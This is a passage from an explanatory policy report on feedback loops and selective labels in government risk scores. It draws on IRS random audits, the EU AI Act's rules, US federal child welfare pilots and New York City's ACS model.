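Labels from random audits are still incomplete. The IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of what individuals underreport. When it adjusts for this, its estimate of the annual loss rises from $145 billion to $278 billion. If examiners regularly overlook one kind of income, a model trained on their findings will miss it too.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

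The IRS divides returns into groups, for example by income and self-employment, and samples randomly within each group, at higher rates in some than in others. Analysts correct for this by giving each audited return a weight of one divided by its chance of selection.

Suppose there are 900,000 ordinary returns, of which the agency audits one in 1,000, and 100,000 from self-employed people, of which it audits one in 100. Examiners find errors in 90 of the 900 ordinary returns and 500 of the 1,000 self-employed ones. The overall error rate is then:

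Unweighted: (90 + 500) / 1,900 = 31%

Weighted: (90 × 1,000 + 500 × 100) / 1,000,000 = 14%

The second figure is the right one, because each ordinary return in the sample represents 1,000 returns and each self-employed one represents 100. The filter that Ensign and colleagues proposed for patrol data works on the same principle. Weighting requires the agency to know every return's chance of selection, and no chance can be zero, because if a formula never selects a certain kind of return, the sample contains none to weight. Very small chances are also a problem, since a few heavily weighted returns can then dominate the estimate.

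### The price of random checks

Random audits find less money than targeted ones. A hypothetical agency can do 10,000 audits a year, and its formula finds 8,000 strong targets worth an average of $6,500 each and 2,000 weaker ones worth $4,000. If the agency replaces 500 of the weaker targets, or 5 percent of all its audits, with random audits worth $1,000 each, it loses $1.5 million, or 2.5 percent of the $60 million it would otherwise find.

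Forty of the 500 random returns come from small cash businesses, which the formula had scored as low risk. Audits of these forty are worth $8,000 each on average. The next year the agency moves its remaining 1,500 weaker audits to such businesses.

| | Strong targets | Weaker targets | Random audits | Cash businesses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random audits | $52m | $8m | – | – | $60m |
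| First year with 5% random | $52m | $6m | $0.5m | – | $58.5m |
| After correcting the formula | $52m | – | $0.5m | $12m | $64.5m |

The random audits cost $1.5 million in the first year, or 2.5 percent of the total, and then reveal a mistake worth $6 million a year. The agency could not have found the mistake from its targeted audits, which included almost no returns of this kind.

The example is favourable to random audits. If the formula didn't have this blind spot, the agency would pay $1.5 million a year to confirm that it worked. An average based on 40 returns is also rough, so a sensible agency would move a few hundred audits first and check the results. Line-by-line audits take longer than most targeted ones, so 500 of them might displace more than 500 targeted audits. The calculation also leaves out the time and worry of audited people who had filed correctly.

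### Clean data and the wrong target

Elzayn and colleagues found a racial gap in IRS audits despite these random samples. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from name and neighbourhood. Using one method that tends to understate the gap and another that tends to overstate it, they estimated that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers for tax year 2014.

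Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. To find out why, the researchers pooled nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and selected the returns that claimed the credit. Because they knew the errors on these returns, they could simulate different rules for choosing which 1.45 percent to audit, the real audit rate for this group. The rates by race in the table come from the method that tends to understate gaps.

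| How the rule ranks returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted underreporting of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| True underreporting of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

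The second and third rows use the same random audits and the same type of model, and differ only in what the model predicts. Predicting credit errors nearly reproduces the IRS's racial gap, while predicting all underreporting reverses it. The problem is the choice of what to predict, so a larger random sample would not have fixed it. The researchers still needed the random audits to compare the rules.

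Credit errors often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and this mistake was more common among Black claimants. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that marriage patterns contribute, since people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. The largest sums came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

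The IRS keeps its formula confidential, but public documents describe its main program for these audits as a search for people who don't qualify for credits, so the evidence that this objective contributes to the gap is strong but indirect. The objective may not explain the whole gap. The actual gap was wider than differences in overclaiming would imply, which suggests that the prediction model added to it.

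Changing the objective to total underreporting would also raise the cost of these audits nearly tenfold at the current audit rate. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. An agency with a fixed budget might have to audit far fewer people, so the IRS's choice of the "wrong target" partly reflects what it could afford.

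### A smaller sample in 2025 and 2026

The random sample had shrunk well before the recent budget cuts. According to GAO, it included about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001, 14,200 for 2015 and 3,400 for 2016. Since then it has usually included about 4,000, and officials expected it to stay at that level.

Not all of those 4,000 returns are random in the earlier sense. The IRS began using AI models to help choose the sample for tax year 2019. For tax year 2021, it drew 1,500 returns in a way that gave every return some chance of selection, so weighting can still correct for differences in those chances. It chose the other 2,500 because the models predicted a large change in tax. Auditing those 2,500 may find more money, but the IRS chose them based on earlier predictions, which is the problem that random audits were meant to avoid.

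The random audit sample once included more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit each year, but since the redesign it has included fewer than 500. If a quarter of such returns contained an error, simple random samples of those sizes would have margins of error of about 1.7 and 3.8 percentage points. To make up for the lost precision, the IRS is exploring ways to include ordinary audits in its estimates of unpaid tax. If it also used those audits to refit its selection models, earlier scores would again influence the labels.

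No published figures show the program's budget or the number of random audits begun in 2025 or 2026, but the IRS as a whole has shrunk. Holtzblatt reports in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* (2026) that 19 percent of IRS staff had left by October 2025 and that Congress cut the agency's funding from $12.3 billion to $11.2 billion for fiscal year 2026. The research division, which produces the estimates of unpaid tax, lost 63 employees who had worked at least part-time on AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

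In May 2025, officials told GAO that they had paused validation of the sampling models because of competing priorities. The next estimates of unpaid tax were due in summer 2026, but Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports a delay. New audits of individual returns fell by 30 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*. With fewer examiners, random audits become harder to defend, because each one takes time from an audit likely to bring in more money.

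### Random checks in child welfare and bail

A tax audit can be a serious burden. About two thirds of audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit take place before the IRS pays the refund, so a family may wait months for money it needs. But the IRS can usually repay people it wrongly doubted. A child welfare agency cannot undo an investigation, and the law may not allow it to open one without a suitable allegation. A court cannot justify jailing people at random, and releasing them at random could endanger others.

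The data would also be less clean, because an investigation or a stay in jail can change the outcome that the model predicts, whereas an audit can't change what a taxpayer has already reported on a return.

Weaker forms of random checking are possible. A child welfare agency with too few investigators could draw lots among referrals near its cutoff, where staff have little reason to prefer one family to another. A court could randomly release, under supervision, some defendants it would narrowly have detained, and never use chance to detain anyone. Both would provide outcomes for cases chosen by chance, but only near the cutoff, so they would not show whether the lowest or highest scores were wrong. Withholding scores at random or comparing lenient and strict judges subjects fewer people to a decision made by lottery, but leaves more outcomes missing.

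To check low scores, an agency could have a second team review a random sample of closed low-scoring referrals without seeing the scores. The team could call the teacher or doctor who made the report and visit only if it found a legal reason. If a county closed 5,000 low-scoring referrals a year and the team found three serious mistakes in a random 100, the best estimate would be 150 mistakes a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 30 to 430. That is too imprecise to retrain a model, but it would give the county some evidence about its low scores.

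## Current rules and new deployments in Europe and the United States

The main rules on public-sector AI in Europe and the United States do not require random checks of this kind. The European Union's AI Act mentions feedback loops, but most of its duties for agencies' risk scores will not apply until December 2027. The US federal government is paying ten child welfare agencies to try predictive models, without asking them to check for feedback. New York City already has such a model, and its disclosures suggest that a feedback loop may have formed there.

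### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of them, including tools that assess a person's risk of offending and tools that help officials examine visa applications. Article 15(4), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" once they are in use. Developers must design these systems to prevent, or at least minimise, the chance that biased results will influence the data the system later takes in, which the Act calls a feedback loop. They must also mitigate any feedback loops that remain.

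A model that adjusts its weights after every case clearly falls under this rule. Analysts in public agencies more often refit a score every year or every few years, and the Act does not define "continue to learn". On a narrow reading, the rule does not cover a model retrained once a year, because each version stays fixed while staff use it. On a broader reading, it does, because the score still influences the records used to train the next version. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, takes the broader view and gives the example of a screening tool that sees outcomes only for the candidates it advanced. No court or regulator is known to have settled the question. The broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, since retraining yearly instead of nightly delays the loop without removing it, but the narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning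 of the words.

Other duties in the EU AI Act make it less important whether a risk score counts as a system that keeps learning. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. This duty applies whether or not the system keeps learning, so it should cover yearly retraining. Article 15(4) also requires high-risk systems to withstand errors that arise from their interaction with people. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts feedback loops among the causes of shifts in a model's data, which suggests that this requirement could apply even to a score with fixed weights.

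A developer could follow all these rules and still miss a feedback loop, because none of them requires a comparison with cases that the score did not influence. For example, the developer of a bail score might examine the records of released defendants, find that predictions match outcomes, and conclude that the data are sound. But the developer would not have tested the predictions for people whom the score had helped to keep in jail.

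Some of the tools most exposed to feedback may also fall outside the high-risk rules. In Los Angeles's Operation LASER, a police stop could raise a person's score, but the points formula might not count as AI because the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Annex III does not clearly cover crime maps that score places instead of people. It does not name child protection, although a score used to decide who receives essential public services could qualify.

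According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, an Annex III system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, even though the Act exempts some preparatory tools. An agency with a listed tool therefore could not avoid the duties by arguing that the score only helps staff prepare a decision.

Developers must also monitor high-risk systems after release, partly to catch problems in those that keep learning. But the Act's explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes police forces' "sensitive operational data" from this monitoring. If that includes patrol logs, developers could not see whether officers were finding more crime in a district because the software had sent them there. Police systems also go in a non-public section of the EU's register.

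### Human oversight, banned predictions and new dates

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias. Agencies must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

The requirement that staff have authority to override the score could help in an office like Allegheny's, where some staff believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides. Awareness of automation bias would help less in Kentucky, where judges seem to have followed recommendations partly to protect themselves from blame. Neither duty would reveal deskilling, because an agency can train its staff and let them override the score without ever testing how well they judge cases when they cannot see it.

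Since February 2025, the Act has also banned the use of AI in the EU to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not apply to tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Its reach depends heavily on the word "solely". A police force that scored people like those on Chicago's list might argue that officers also weighed other evidence, and the tool could then be high-risk but legal. Where the ban does apply, it prevents feedback loops without requiring anyone to detect them first.

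The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amended law took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that the duties for Annex III systems will now start on 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments did not change rules already in force, so the ban on certain crime predictions still applies.

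The delay gives agencies another 16 months to collect records under existing scores, and some of those records could train the models that the rules will eventually cover. However, another amendment may help agencies check their scores. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law now gives a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. An agency needs data on ethnicity, for example, to find out whether errors are growing for one ethnic group.

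### The US federal programme for child welfare

The US government has no equivalent of Article 15(4) for state and local agencies, but it is encouraging them to adopt risk scores. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which funds state child welfare programmes, published a brief in favour of predictive models on 5 March 2026, after meeting outside experts and officials in December 2025. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (ACF, 2026) argues that manual risk forms take too long and predict poorly, and that models using existing case records are more accurate and consistent. It cites randomised trials as evidence that such tools could make children safer, but in the Colorado trial that measured hospital visits, the main result was only just statistically significant.

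Caseworkers supply many of the records that models use, so the brief draws too sharp a contrast between forms and models. In *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, for instance, Washington (2025) counted at least 70 data points from caseworkers' family assessments among the inputs to one New York City model. An automated score can therefore reflect the errors and deliberate adjustments in manual forms.

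In May 2026 ACF offered $6 million for three-year pilots. It received 21 applications and chose ten jurisdictions in August: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets about $600,000, and the pilots were due to begin on 30 September. According to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, some will use models to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or reducing paperwork. The hotline projects could most directly create a feedback loop, because their scores can affect whether anyone investigates a family.

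The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) required applicants to explain how they would monitor their models continuously, but its conditions leave out most of what an evaluator would need to detect feedback.

| What applicants had to plan | What ACF did not specify |
|---|---|
| Recalibrate the model by re-examining its weights | Which years of records to use, or how to handle cases that earlier scores influenced |
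| Set and evaluate risk thresholds, with room for overrides | How to learn what happens to families below the threshold |
| Support staff in using the tool alongside their own judgment | Any test of staff's judgment without the tool |
| Measure activities and outcomes | A comparison group, or outcomes from outside the agency |

The first omission matters most. Refitting a model on recent records is a sensible response to changes in law or in the families an agency sees, but it can also create a feedback loop by training the model on records that its earlier scores influenced.

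The pilot could end before feedback appears. Suppose a state takes a year to build its model, starts using it in September 2027 and, like Allegheny, predicts an outcome over two years. The first scored families would have complete outcomes in September 2029, just as the grant ends. Any retraining during the pilot would have to use cases from before the model was in use. The evaluation could therefore find no feedback, even though feedback could begin soon afterwards, once the state retrained the model on families it had scored. A state that predicted an outcome over six months could see feedback much earlier.

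ACF also gave evaluation little weight when it scored the applications. Evaluation was worth 10 of the 120 points, the same as the bonus for joining the agency's foster care initiative, while experience and organisational capacity were worth 40. Recipients may not spend the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, although they earned credit in the scoring for experience with "bias mitigation". It is unclear whether a state could use its grant to find out if a feedback loop was widening a racial gap.

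The grantees can still do more than ACF requires. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) describes plans to build and maintain the state's model internally, train staff and evaluate the results. Agency analysts could record who saw each score and mark those cases in later training data. They could also hide the score in some cases at random, as Larimer County did, to create a comparison group. Adding one is much easier before a tool goes live than after every office is using it.

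Federal rules on AI in government do not fill these gaps. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it afterwards and train the people who operate it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum could apply to the IRS's audit scores, but it does not bind state hotlines or city police departments. Like the EU's rules, it also has the weakness that an agency can monitor a score's accuracy using only its own records.

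### New York City's model

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used a risk score in open investigations since May 2018. Ten days into each case, the model estimates every child's chance of being the subject of a confirmed allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The case's score is that of the child at highest risk. ACS opens about 50,000 investigations a year, and a quality assurance unit reviews the 6 percent with the highest scores, roughly 3,000 cases.

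Reviewers look for gaps in the investigator's work and ask the field office to fix them. According to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), a senior specialist may tell investigators to interview more people, refer the family to services or consult the agency's lawyers. ACS does not tell a family or its lawyers that the model flagged the family.

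New York City publishes an annual list of its algorithmic tools under a 2021 law. In the latest list, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the Administration for Children's Services (ACS) reports that neither reviewers nor investigators see the scores. This safeguard is useful but partial, because the unit picks cases for review by score, and anyone who knows this can infer that a case under review ranked near the top.

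The same disclosure contains the best public evidence of a possible feedback loop through retraining in child welfare. ACS retrained the model in 2025 on investigations from 2012 to 2022, and the tool was in use for about two fifths of that period. The original training cases, which The Markup dates to 2013 and 2014, all predated the launch. ACS said it retrained the model to address "data drift" caused partly by changes in policy and practice. If the reviews themselves caused some of the drift, retraining would have built their effect into the new model.

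Reviews could raise or lower the new model's risk estimates. Suppose 10 percent of a group of high-scoring families would have a confirmed allegation without a review, but extra interviews uncover more abuse and raise the figure to 12 percent. If 40 percent of the group's training cases had a review, the new model would estimate the group's risk at 10.8 percent. If reviews instead prevented abuse and lowered the figure to 8 percent, the estimate would be 9.2 percent.

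A higher estimate would help keep similar families near the top of the list, ahead of others whose risk might be just as high. It would not lead to more reviews, because the unit can handle only about 3,000 a year. The second possibility would push similar families down the list, even if they were safe only because of the reviews.

ACS does not know which of these happened. A spokesperson told The Markup that the agency had not studied how the extra review affects a case, and that designing such an experiment was not feasible. Analysts may be able to estimate the effect without an experiment by comparing cases that just made the list with cases that just missed it, much as researchers did with Virginia's sentencing scores. If there were 1,000 cases on each side of the cutoff every year and a tenth had a confirmed allegation, analysts could use four years of data to estimate the effect of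 a review to within about 1.3 percentage points. Hospital records could then help show whether reviews changed the amount of harm or only the amount that investigators found.

The 2025 update also extended the model to families in CARES, a programme that handles some reports without an ordinary investigation. ACS trained the model only on closed investigations, so its predictions for CARES families depend on how similar those families are to the ones it investigated. This selective labels problem would exist even without a feedback loop.

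### Objections and the city's replies

Critics have focused on the model's inputs. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) objects that past contact with ACS counts towards the score even when investigators found no abuse or neglect, so past surveillance can justify more of it. The city's disclosure confirms that previous investigations are an input but does not give their weight. A review does not add an investigation to a family's history, since one is already open. But it could add a confirmed allegation, which might raise the family's score if someone reported them again.

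In *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) studied one of the agency's models through public documents and 39 interviews with 12 Black parents. The study concludes that neighbourhood, use of services and case history act as stand-ins for race. Parents described feeling judged by decisions they could not see. Their accounts are good evidence of what it is like to live under this system, but they cannot be used to separate the effect of a score from the effect of the investigation around it.

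ACS had answered similar criticism in 2025, when its spokesperson told The Markup that "no predictive tool is entirely free from bias", and that the agency uses current as well as past data and checks whether the model performs similarly across racial groups. Adding current data makes the model less dependent on old patterns, but it also brings in records that the tool may have influenced. An internal audit found that the model identified past cases of severe harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether a child was under one year old. According to the audit, most flagged cases would still not end in severe harm.

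The state comptroller, who audits the city, raised a broader objection on 27 August 2026, when a follow-up to a 2023 audit found that the city had only partly carried out all three recommendations. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city's technology office had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. Some risk assessments were still voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The technology office replied that it was reviewing the recommendations and pointed to the record number of tools in its March report. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will assess tools and take complaints from the public, was due by June. By August the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing about the office's work.

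Despite these gaps, the city's annual list provides more information about retraining than the federal grant conditions would. Anyone can compare the date ACS first used the model with the years of its training data and see that a loop was possible. The list does not identify which training cases had a review, so outsiders cannot measure the loop.

New York City will also have to study how algorithmic tools affect its employees, under the City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). If the study covers ACS, researchers could ask quality assurance staff to choose cases for review without the model and compare their choices with those of colleagues who have never relied on it.
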